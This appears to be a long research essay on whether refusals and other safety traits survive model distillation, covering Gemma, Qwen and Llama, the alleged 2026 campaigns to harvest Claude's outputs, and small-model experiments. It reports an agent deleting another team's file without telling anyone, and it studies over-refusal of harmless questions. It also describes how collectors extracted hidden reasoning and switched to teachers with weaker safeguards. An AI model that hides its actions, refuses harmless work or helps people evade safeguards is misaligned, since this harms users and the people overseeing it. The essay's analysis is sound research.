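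The experiment shows that a teacher's effect depends on what the student has already learned, even with the same data, and that later training can change the outcome. When He and colleagues gave all their mid-trained students the same post-training, the gains in reasoning remained, while the gap in factual recall narrowed or reversed for the larger teachers. The experiment did not measure refusals, but a safety disposition that a student picks up in pre-training could likewise strengthen or weaken in post-training, so a test of the final chatbot would not show how much the earlier teacher contributed.

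A student's improvement after distillation is also weak evidence that it has taken on its teacher's particular traits. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 24 different teachers, none of them post-trained. One teacher matched the student in size and amount of training and differed only in its random seed, yet it improved the student's average benchmark accuracy by 1.5 percent over ordinary training.

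Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter one produced a gain of 4.3 percent and the 8-billion-parameter one only 2.8 percent. The Gemma team had seen something similar in its one published test of teacher size for Gemma 3, where a smaller teacher gave better perplexity in short training runs and a larger one did in long runs. The team suspected that a worse teacher helps in short runs by regularising the student, which keeps it from fitting the training text too closely. Part of the effect of distillation in pre-training may therefore have little to do with the teacher's knowledge, let alone its refusal behaviour.

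### Gemma 4: a similar recipe, with text from Gemini

The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers five models, the largest with 31 billion parameters. It describes pre-training and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, which implies distillation at both stages, but it gives no new details about the teacher or the number of sampled tokens. The main change in post-training is a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

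Google stated that it had used the Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data for Gemma 4, and that it may also have used fine-tuned versions of internal models, in a document prepared for the European Union, *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). So Gemma 4 learned from text written by larger models, whether or not it also learned from their probabilities.

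The summary does not give the amount of this text or the stage at which Gemma 4 was trained on it. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an outside evaluation, gave the summary a C for transparency, mainly because Google provided general descriptions where the official template calls for details.

Without those details, nobody outside Google can tell whether Gemma 4 learned a given refusal from text generated by Gemini, from a teacher model's probabilities, or from later reinforcement learning.

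### The safety results

Gemma 2 has the most useful published numbers of the three generations, because the team reported them by size and only two of its three models had a teacher in pre-training. Human raters compared each model's replies to safety prompts with GPT-4o's, and the score in the table counts a tie as half a win. ToxiGen measures how toxic a model's output is when the prompt concerns minority groups, and lower is better. The last column gives accuracy on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a bias test. The text of these questions does not settle the answer, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype.

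| Model | Pre-training targets | Safety score against GPT-4o | ToxiGen toxicity | BBQ, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 7B | Actual next tokens | 42.8% | 38.8 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | Teacher's probabilities | 57.5% | 48.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | Teacher's probabilities | 57.8% | 39.3 | 88.6 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | Actual next tokens | 55.0% | 38.4 | 86.0 |

The 27-billion-parameter model did about as well with the raters as the two smaller models, although it was pre-trained without a teacher. Pre-training on a teacher's probabilities was evidently not necessary for a good score. All three models later went through post-training, which is the more likely source of their shared improvement over Gemma 1.1. But the models also differ in size and in how much text they were trained on, so the comparison cannot rule out a smaller contribution from pre-training distillation.

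However, the ToxiGen toxicity score, where lower is better, rose from 29.6 for the smallest Gemma 1.1 model to 48.3 for the smallest Gemma 2 model. A distilled model can evidently gain a preference for safer replies in conversation while its toxicity score gets worse.

Google also measures how often its models break its safety policies, which cover hate speech, dangerous instructions, sexual content and other harms. Testers send many machine-written hostile prompts, and human raters judge the answers. This measure is close to an unsafe-response rate, but Google published only descriptions of the results, without figures. It described the rate as significantly lower overall for Gemma 2 and low overall for Gemma 3.

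Google reported major improvements in Gemma 4 over earlier Gemma models in every category, with minimal violations at every size and few unjustified refusals. The testers ran Gemma 4 without safety filters, so the results reflect the behavior of the weights alone. But Google gave no figures, so readers can't tell whether the smallest model is as safe as the largest.

Several parts of the recipe could have produced these results without any help from logits:

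- **Filtering before pre-training.** The team removed unsafe material from the documents, with the stated aim of making both the pre-trained models and the chatbots less likely to produce harmful content.
- **Filtering before post-training.** It deleted examples with unsafe or toxic model outputs, which can leave a student more cautious than its teacher.
- **Direct safety training.** For Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the team used both fine-tuning and RLHF to steer the chatbots away from undesirable behavior.

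In all three generations, the Gemma team also included training examples that encouraged hedging, attribution to the supplied text, and refusals to answer when the model might otherwise make something up. The team found that these examples improved factual accuracy without lowering other scores. The team's choice of examples, rather than the teacher's own habits, may therefore explain why a Gemma model admits it doesn't know something.

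None of the ablations (experiments that remove or change one step of the recipe) isolates the effect of distillation on safety. For Gemma 2, the team compared students trained with and without a teacher, but only on ability. For Gemma 3, the team varied the teacher's size and measured only perplexity. The Gemma 4 report has no test of distillation. To attribute the safety results to logits, the team would have to train the same student on the same prompts with and without the teacher's probabilities, and measure both refusals and over-refusal.

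### What other developers disclose

The 2025 Qwen3 technical report describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained its small models. The largest models went through four stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning. For the models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and one larger sparse model, the team replaced most of this post-training with distillation. These students first trained on text that the large models had written, then underwent on-policy distillation from a large model's logits.

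Qwen3's small models had less separate training after distillation than Gemma's, so they are better candidates for finding dispositions that came from a teacher. But they learned first from text and then from logits, so their refusals would not show which method had transferred them. The Qwen team compared distillation with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but not on safety. Distillation gave better results with about a tenth of the computing time.

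When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it had distilled the mid-sized model, Maverick, from a much larger one called Behemoth during pre-training. The loss combined Behemoth's probabilities with the actual next tokens, and the balance between them changed as training went on. Maverick then went through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so any refusals it gives could easily come from that later training, as with Gemma 2.

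DeepSeek, by contrast, made its small R1 models by fine-tuning other companies' open models on text that R1 had written.

Google's Flash models are smaller and cheaper than its main Gemini models. The *Gemma 2* report mentions that Gemini 1.5 used distillation, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 states that Flash-size and smaller models learned from a reduced set of a teacher's next-token probabilities.

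More recent Google DeepMind documents are harder to interpret. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* describes the model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes that model as based on Gemini 3 Flash. "Based on" could mean that Google distilled the earlier model, removed parts of it, trained it further or combined these methods.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family describes every later member as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro. The equivalent summary for Gemma 4 has the same wording, yet that family includes a 12-billion-parameter model that the Gemma team trained from scratch. Google therefore uses the phrase too broadly for it to establish that a Flash model learned from a teacher's logits, or even that it began with another model's weights.

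Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, contains one indirect clue about how the model was trained. It lists a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but says that in some subjects the model's knowledge stops at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. That would fit either further training of an existing model on newer material or a new student whose teacher or training data had the same gaps.

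OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed less about their small models, and neither published a distillation recipe for GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025. A small model may not have been distilled from the large one in its family, since a company can train both separately on similar data and give both the same safety training. If the two then refuse the same requests, the shared safety training is enough to explain it.

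### Comparing large and small models in 2026

Independent tests can show how models behave even when their developers publish few numbers. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of its own safety tests with reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

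Two of the benchmarks measure resistance to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. For each of 54 models, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, had a rate of 5.7 percent for chemical weapons and 6.2 percent for biological ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4 percent for chemical weapons.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes another benchmark, which tests whether AI agents cheat on ordinary work, a disposition that refusal tests miss. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

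GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The two Gemini models belong to different generations, so the gap between them could reflect other changes Google made to its training between the releases just as easily as a safeguard that Flash lost when Google made a smaller model.

Cheating may also have little to do with distillation. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if the scoring of its training tasks has loopholes, and a student can go through reinforcement learning after distillation. A student that cheats more than its teacher may have learned to cheat at that stage.

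For refusals, the most informative comparison would be between a large and a small model of the same generation, with a known teacher and no external safeguards. The jailbreak figures for Neon and Astra do not allow this comparison because the models come from different companies, and a commercial model's protection against attacks can include classifiers outside its weights. Google tested every size of Gemma 4 without such filters but published no rates from those tests.

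## Developers who see only a rival's API

A company that distils its own model can train on anything the teacher computes, but a rival can train only on what the teacher's API returns, which for most of the strongest models is text. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese AI companies of collecting enormous quantities of this text without permission to train their own models. Anthropic also argued that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards.

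Anthropic is plainly right about protections outside the model's weights. Its argument about refusals is plausible, but its February and September accounts contain no measurements. That argument also depends more on which prompts the collectors sent and which responses they kept than on their lack of logits.

### The allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*), where an exchange is one prompt and its reply. By September, it was accusing seven Chinese developers (*Threat intelligence report September 2026*).

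| Company and its models | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Written reasoning, software engineering, long agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision, written reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Reasoning, grading of answers |
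| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | Coding, tool use |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Written reasoning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Replies to its own users' conversations and coding sessions |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | Transcripts bought from resellers |

The September figures cover periods of different lengths, so they can't be used to rank the companies, but they suggest how fast the collecting grew. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives an earlier figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges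 twice.

Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and found that Zhipu had used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build the reinforcement learning environments in which it trains its own models.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, which was not on Anthropic's list. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also tied some of the text to particular student models, writing that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on a significant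 amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

The advisory lists 12 models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Either the dates or the list must be wrong, so it is risky to rely on the advisory alone to match a particular student model with a particular teacher.

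OpenAI had also complained in February, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' output, according to Just Security.

### Replies and doubts

When TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February allegations or answered journalists' questions about them. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China's government warned in September of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

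Accounts also differ on how much the copying mattered. The three agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives it less weight. It describes the benefits as very uneven, with large gains for an ability that a developer has no training pipeline for and smaller ones elsewhere. It also considers most distillation fairly benign, with developers spending many tokens on processing and refining data they already have. Anthropic's account of Zhipu's cleaning work fits part of that description, although the text Zhipu was cleaning had come from Claude.

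Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February account it used the campaigns to argue for US controls on chip exports to China. Both facts are reasons for some caution about its estimates of what distillation contributed. They give less reason to doubt that the exchanges took place, since Anthropic can see its own traffic and says it traced several campaigns to particular companies with high confidence.

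### What the collectors asked Claude

Most of the prompts Anthropic describes asked for work that Claude does well and seldom refuses. One typical example told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Claude's answers to tens of thousands of variations on this prompt would teach a student model a good deal about data analysis, but they would contain almost no refusals.

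Some of the collection was broader. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Customers ask for many things, including some that Claude refuses, so those exchanges probably contained more refusals than a set of data-analysis prompts would. DeepSeek also forwarded requests, but Anthropic found that it picked them from people using coding tools, so its sample would have leaned towards programming.

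DeepSeek and others also used Claude as a grader. Claude scored answers against a list of criteria, and the developer could use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student then learns which of its own answers Claude scored highly, without imitating Claude's text. If the criteria cover only whether a program works, the scores pass on nothing about when Claude would decline to write it. A criterion about harm could pass on some of Claude's caution, but Anthropic does not report one.

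A developer can also ask a teacher to write differently than it would by default. According to the February account, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought the likely purpose was to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, a student could have learned political evasiveness from Claude's text, even though the evasiveness came from DeepSeek's instructions.

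Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu sought a more dangerous ability, hacking. Its researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking puzzles and tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable. Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks, and Zhipu eventually gave up on that model. It then collected solutions from another US company's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

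In that episode, the safeguards affected the training data by changing which models served as teachers. A developer who switches models whenever one refuses or a filter intervenes will end up with text from the most compliant models available. The resulting student may be less cautious than the best-protected model the developer tried to copy, even if it faithfully reproduces its training data.

### Final answers, summaries and full reasoning

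None of the campaigns that Anthropic describes involved token probabilities, but the agencies' list of Moonshot's teachers includes several models that could have supplied them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini can return the probabilities of their most likely tokens. OpenAI has published the weights of another listed model, GPT-oss-20b, so Moonshot could have computed all of its logits. The agencies name the abilities that Moonshot sought from its teachers as a group and do not attribute particular gains to any one teacher.

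Even when an API returns no probabilities, some of its text contains much more information than the rest. Suppose a programmer asks a reasoning model why an online shop crashes when a customer's basket is empty. The final answer might be ten lines of corrected code. A summary of the model's reasoning might add that it traced the crash to a missing check. The full reasoning could run to several pages, including two wrong guesses and the test that ruled them out. Training on the full reasoning gives a student model an example of how the teacher searched for the fix, which the final answer leaves out.

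The same applies when the teacher refuses to say which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The final answer shows only the refusal. The full reasoning might include the possibility that the user is a worried parent, followed by a detail in the request that suggests an intention to hurt somebody. A student trained on such reasoning might pick up some of the teacher's judgement about borderline requests as well as its wording.

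Anthropic and OpenAI both withhold the full reasoning of their current models, and collectors have tried to get it. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces a plausible reconstruction that may differ from its original reasoning. Others obtained the original reasoning. Anthropic says Alibaba built training data from such text and used it for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

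In a test by Anthropic, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that a model must fix, while a student trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. These figures come from 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site about the defences that Anthropic announced in October. Full reasoning helped more than summaries, by 8.6 points. The article does not identify the student or give its score before distillation, so the fraction of the total gain that the summaries preserved is unknown.

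In November 2026, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, an account of its own defences. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, first by fine-tuning and then with a little reinforcement learning. Students that learned from exact reasoning again did better than those that learned from summaries.

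Both results concern ability, so they don't show whether a student that learns from full reasoning also refuses more often or in better-chosen cases. If the developer collected reasoning only about tasks the teacher completed, a student might even learn from it how to do something harmful without learning the teacher's reasons for declining.

### How Anthropic protects the reasoning

Anthropic's defences are mainly meant to keep collectors from getting Claude's full reasoning. Claude's API returns the reasoning in an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. The API now checks that the conversation before the block is the one that produced it, because collectors had edited conversations to get Claude to reveal the block's contents. If the conversation has changed, the customer gets an error or can choose to continue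 without the block. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

Anthropic also runs classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and bans accounts that it links to a distillation campaign. 许 reports that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, and that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. The defenses also affect customers, who may need to change software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten it.

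Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing what fell as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", so the estimate doesn't cover final answers. Anthropic still has to give those to any customer it hasn't identified as a distiller. Refusals appear in final answers, so a collector who wanted to copy Claude's refusals could still gather them.

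OpenAI reports a similar improvement. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier messages succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. He objects to the trend, pointing out that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and that the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Withholding it from distillers also hides it from the people who need to supervise the model.

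The US agencies also advise AI companies to alter their replies subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the text is less useful as training data. A student would then learn from different text than other customers receive, which could have unpredictable effects. If the alterations affected refusals or warnings, the student could become more or less cautious than the teacher, and its developer might never know why.

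### Would a copy keep the safeguards?

Anthropic strengthened its claim during the year. In February it wrote that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" safeguards. In September it wrote that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorised company distils it. The October account says instead that companies have released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards". That could be true even if all of Claude's refusals had transferred, because the safeguards could still be too weak for the model's abilities.

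The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, similarly warns that if somebody replicates a model's core capabilities without the matching safety measures, people may use a powerful model without appropriate protection. This leaves open whether text distillation actually copies the capabilities without the safety measures. There are three reasons to think it often will, and they have different implications for the comparison with logits.

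Exchanges collected through a rival's API may include few prompts that elicit refusals. If Claude refused one coding prompt in 10,000, a rate chosen only for illustration, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain about 1,300 refusals and Alibaba's 151 million about 15,000. Those numbers aren't trivial, but the refusals would make up only 0.01% of the data, and most would concern subjects close to programming, such as malware. A student model might learn to refuse to write computer viruses without learning anything about how to handle requests involving biological viruses.

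Logits would be of limited help here. They would show how close Claude came to refusing each coding request, but a rival with logits for the same prompts would still face much the same gap on other subjects.

A developer collecting solutions to programming problems will keep the ones that work. An automatic filter for working programs would remove refusals along with wrong answers, even if nobody intended to make the student less cautious. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data and that Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of answers, but not that either company deleted refusals. Other researchers have trained student models on sampled text with and without refusals to measure the effect of removing them.

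The same filter would do similar damage to logit distillation unless the developer kept the prompt and scored another answer to it. Text is much easier to inspect than a stored table of probabilities, so the developer can search it for refusals and put them back, or collect more of them.

Distillation does not copy protections outside a model's weights. A student that imitated Claude perfectly would still lack the classifier that screens requests for help with biological weapons, along with the identity checks, the usage limits and the staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Anyone who wants these protections for a copied model has to recreate them.

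Logits don't carry external safeguards either, and may not even show their effects. Suppose a classifier cuts off a model's answer to a dangerous request. The saved text ends abruptly or contains a notice that the company has blocked the request, but the model's logits at that point would show how it was about to continue the answer. A student trained on the text, including the notice, might learn to write similar notices in response to similar requests. That would imitate the classifier's effect on those requests, but the student would still have no independent check on its own output.

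A customer who tests Claude through its API may encounter both Claude's own refusals and Anthropic's external safeguards, such as a classifier. If a student trained on Claude's text answers dangerous requests more often, the reason could be that it lacks those safeguards, even if it refuses as often as Claude itself does. To find out, a tester would have to query both models without external safeguards, which usually requires the teacher's owner to cooperate.

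Anthropic found that a student trained on a frontier model's output gained abilities useful for biological or cyber misuse, even though that output contained little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which improves performance on nearly every task. If refusals do not transfer in the same way, the student becomes more dangerous overall.

Students can reasonably be expected to learn more of a teacher's reasoning than its refusals, since almost every reply to a hard question demonstrates reasoning and very few demonstrate a refusal. But some traits spread beyond the subjects in the training text, so a teacher's caution might too. Anthropic's September account does not describe a test of refusals on the same students, so the size of the difference cannot be determined from it.

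### Safety tests of the accused companies' models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested several models from DeepSeek, one of the accused companies. The most resistant of them, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the US models. This fits Anthropic's prediction, but the result could have been the same if DeepSeek had never trained on Claude's text and had done less safety training of its own.

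Several other influences on such a result are hard to remove, including the developer's own training. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes new reinforcement learning methods for training the model to carry out long tasks as an agent. Such training can strengthen or weaken refusals regardless of what text the model learned from earlier. DeepSeek's alleged interest in censorship-safe answers suggests that it also deliberately trained in some dispositions of its own choosing.

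Even the source of an ability is difficult to identify from outside. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled cyber capabilities from leading US models while developing GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu applied its previous model's fine-tuning recipe to a larger and more varied set of practice environments. Both accounts could be correct, and testing the finished model would not reveal how much distillation and the expanded environments each contributed. The source of a refusal is harder to identify because the developer can change refusals late in training with relatively few examples.

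There is also no single teacher to compare the student with. The agencies list 12 models for DeepSeek and more for Moonshot, from four US developers with different rules about what to refuse. If a Kimi model answers a question that Claude would refuse, it may have lost Claude's refusal, or it may have copied an answer from another teacher that answers such questions.

A test through the API and a test of the downloaded weights could also give different unsafe-response rates for the same student. While a model is available only through its developer's API, the developer can screen requests and ban accounts. Once people can download the weights, they can run the model without those controls and can also train away its refusals. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, planning to release them about two weeks after it launched the model on its own service.

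To isolate the effect of distillation, Z.ai or DeepSeek would have to train two models from the same starting weights, with the same later training, and give only one of them the text from Claude. If that model refused less than the other, the text would be the cause. If both answered the same dangerous requests, the cause would be the starting weights or the company's own training. A third model, trained on Claude's replies with the refusals deleted, would show how much depended on filtering. Comparisons of finished models, including Gray Swan's tracker, lack such a control model.

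## Text copies trained with and without refusals

Fine-tuning on another model's text can teach a student to refuse dangerous requests. It can also weaken refusals the student already had, and in one experiment this happened even though most of the training text consisted of refusals. The evidence comes from experiments on small open models, where researchers know exactly what text the students were trained on, unlike in the API campaigns against Claude.

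### Early copies of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on conversations with ChatGPT, and some concluded that the resulting models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such conversations. Most of the text came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats.

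Crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated about 70 percent of the best students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The students had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA model also gave a list 13 percent of the time, and the student with the most training did so 81 percent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list in 83 percent of cases. GPT-4 judged that 98 percent of the student's answers had an authoritative tone, up from 57 percent before training.

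The students did not pick up ChatGPT's knowledge. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training on the general conversations and 15 afterwards, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained it on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, it scored 27. The 2024 conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, added a summarisation test on which the general conversations raised the same model's score from 27.3 to 30.7 and targeted summaries raised it to 33.6. Training on sampled text could therefore transfer an ability, but it worked best when the transfer prompts covered that ability.

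The students also became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's text. The test gave each model the opening of a passage and ran an automatic toxicity detector on its continuation. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a student inherits its teacher's safety guidelines, because it learns to abstain as ChatGPT does. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, since a student could write politely and still explain how to make a nerve agent. The researchers did not report an unsafe-response rate.

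They also didn't test whether training a student on polite conversations between people would have reduced toxicity just as much. Their students, GPT-2 and the original LLaMA, were pre-trained models with no safety training that distillation could remove.

### Giving refusals to a student that has none

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, measured refusals directly. They fine-tuned each of four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 dangerous requests with refusals. Another model had first rewritten each refusal as a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", followed by reasons. The training step is the same as in text distillation, although Kim and Kim were not trying to copy a particular chatbot.

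Llama 3.1 8B then complied with only 2 percent of requests on each of two tests of plainly harmful prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a similar earlier finding, that a training set with about 5 percent refusals is often enough to produce safe answers to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

The same Llama student was much worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. On two tests of harmless questions with alarming wording, it answered only 39 and 41 percent, refusing, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. It also refused too little on four harder safety tests, some with jailbreaks, where it complied with an average of 21 percent of the requests.

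Kim and Kim traced much of the over-refusal to the stock sentence. When they deleted it and kept only the reasons, the student answered 71 and 60 percent of the harmless questions and still complied with only 2 and 6 percent of the harmful ones. When the reasons named the dangerous act, such as counterfeiting, instead of referring to "this kind of behavior", the student answered 80 and 72 percent of the harmless questions and complied with 4 and 5 percent of the harmful ones.

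A stock refusal is easy to learn from text because nearly the same tokens appear every time. But it contains no information about what made the request dangerous, so a student can learn to connect it with words such as "blow up". A developer who collects a teacher's refusals may get many short ones like this. They will improve the student's score on a simple safety test, but the student may learn little of the teacher's judgement.

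### A medical model copied from harmless answers

A student's training data may also contain no refusals. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 medical questions from public datasets to Meditron-7B, an open medical model. They used 25,000 of its answers to fine-tune Llama 3 8B with LoRA for about $12. They then tested the teacher, the student and the untuned Llama model on harmful medical requests, such as how to forge a prescription, and labeled the answers with an automatic safety classifier.

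| Test prompts | Untuned Llama 3 8B | Meditron-7B (teacher) | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 written by hand | 46% unsafe | 66% unsafe | 86% unsafe |
| 5,000 generated by a model | 48% unsafe | 49% unsafe | 65% unsafe |

Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transfers in text distillation while safety collapses. The student was less safe than the model it started from, but the experiment does not show that copying Meditron caused the drop.

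With 50 prompts, each answer changes the rate by 2 percentage points, and the uncertainty around the student's 86 percent unsafe rate runs from roughly 74 to 93 percent. The direction of the difference between the student and its teacher, Meditron, is more certain than its size. The two models' labels agreed on 40 of the 50 prompts. Because the student gave 43 unsafe answers and Meditron gave 33, the student must have been unsafe on every prompt where Meditron was, and on ten others. If the two models were equally safe, all ten disagreements would go in the same direction only about once in 500 tries.

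On the larger test, the student's rate of unsafe answers was 18 points above the untuned model's, down from 40, and the gap between Meditron and the untuned model almost disappeared. Another model produced the 5,000 prompts by paraphrasing each original prompt about 100 times, so they are less varied than 5,000 separately written prompts would be. An appendix table's total of 1,736 unsafe answers for the student, which would make it the safest of the three models, is probably a misprint, because the category counts in the same table add up to 3,263, which matches the 65 percent.

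Jahan and Sun report that Meditron gave a substantive answer, rather than abstaining, to only 14 percent of the hand-written prompts, yet the classifier labeled 66 percent of its replies unsafe. If both figures are right, at least half of the replies were unsafe without being substantive answers, which suggests that one of the two measures is unreliable.

Jahan and Sun describe their teacher, Meditron, as a safety-aligned model, but EPFL's *Model Card for Meditron-7B-v1.0* contradicts this. EPFL, a Swiss university, made the model by continuing to pre-train Llama 2 7B on medical text. The card describes a foundation model "without finetuning or instruction-tuning" and warns that it is not yet adapted to deliver medical knowledge safely. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), the paper that introduced the family, contains the same warning. In *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024), even the 70-billion-parameter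 Meditron did no better on a medical safety test than Llama 3 8B Instruct, a general chatbot about a ninth of its size.

Meditron itself gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the hand-written prompts, so a perfect copy would have done the same. Because Meditron gave few refusals to copy, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a safer teacher's refusals survive text distillation.

Jahan and Sun call their student's starting point a base model, which usually means one without chat or safety training. Such a model may respond to a dangerous question by rambling or writing more questions, which a classifier can label safe. Fine-tuning on 25,000 answers teaches it to answer, and Jahan and Sun report that the share of substantive answers rose from 78 to 94 percent. That rise could explain some of the increase in unsafe answers, but it is too small to explain all of it.

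Fine-tuning can make a model less safe no matter who wrote the training text. Jahan and Sun did not train a second student on the same medical questions with answers from people or another model, so their results can't separate this general damage from copying. A student trained on about 1,000 of Meditron's answers to questions from one dataset was unsafe on 68 percent of the hand-written prompts, and students trained on 5,000 and 10,000 answers from the full mixture were unsafe on 76 and 86 percent. General damage from fine-tuning could produce the same pattern.

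There is little evidence that the student came to resemble Meditron. On ordinary medical questions, the student's answers scored 0.42 on one measure of similarity in meaning to Meditron's, where 1 is identical, while the untuned model's scored 0.50. On a second measure, the student was slightly closer than the untuned model, at 0.35 compared with 0.32.

### Harmless text from a safe teacher and an unsafe one

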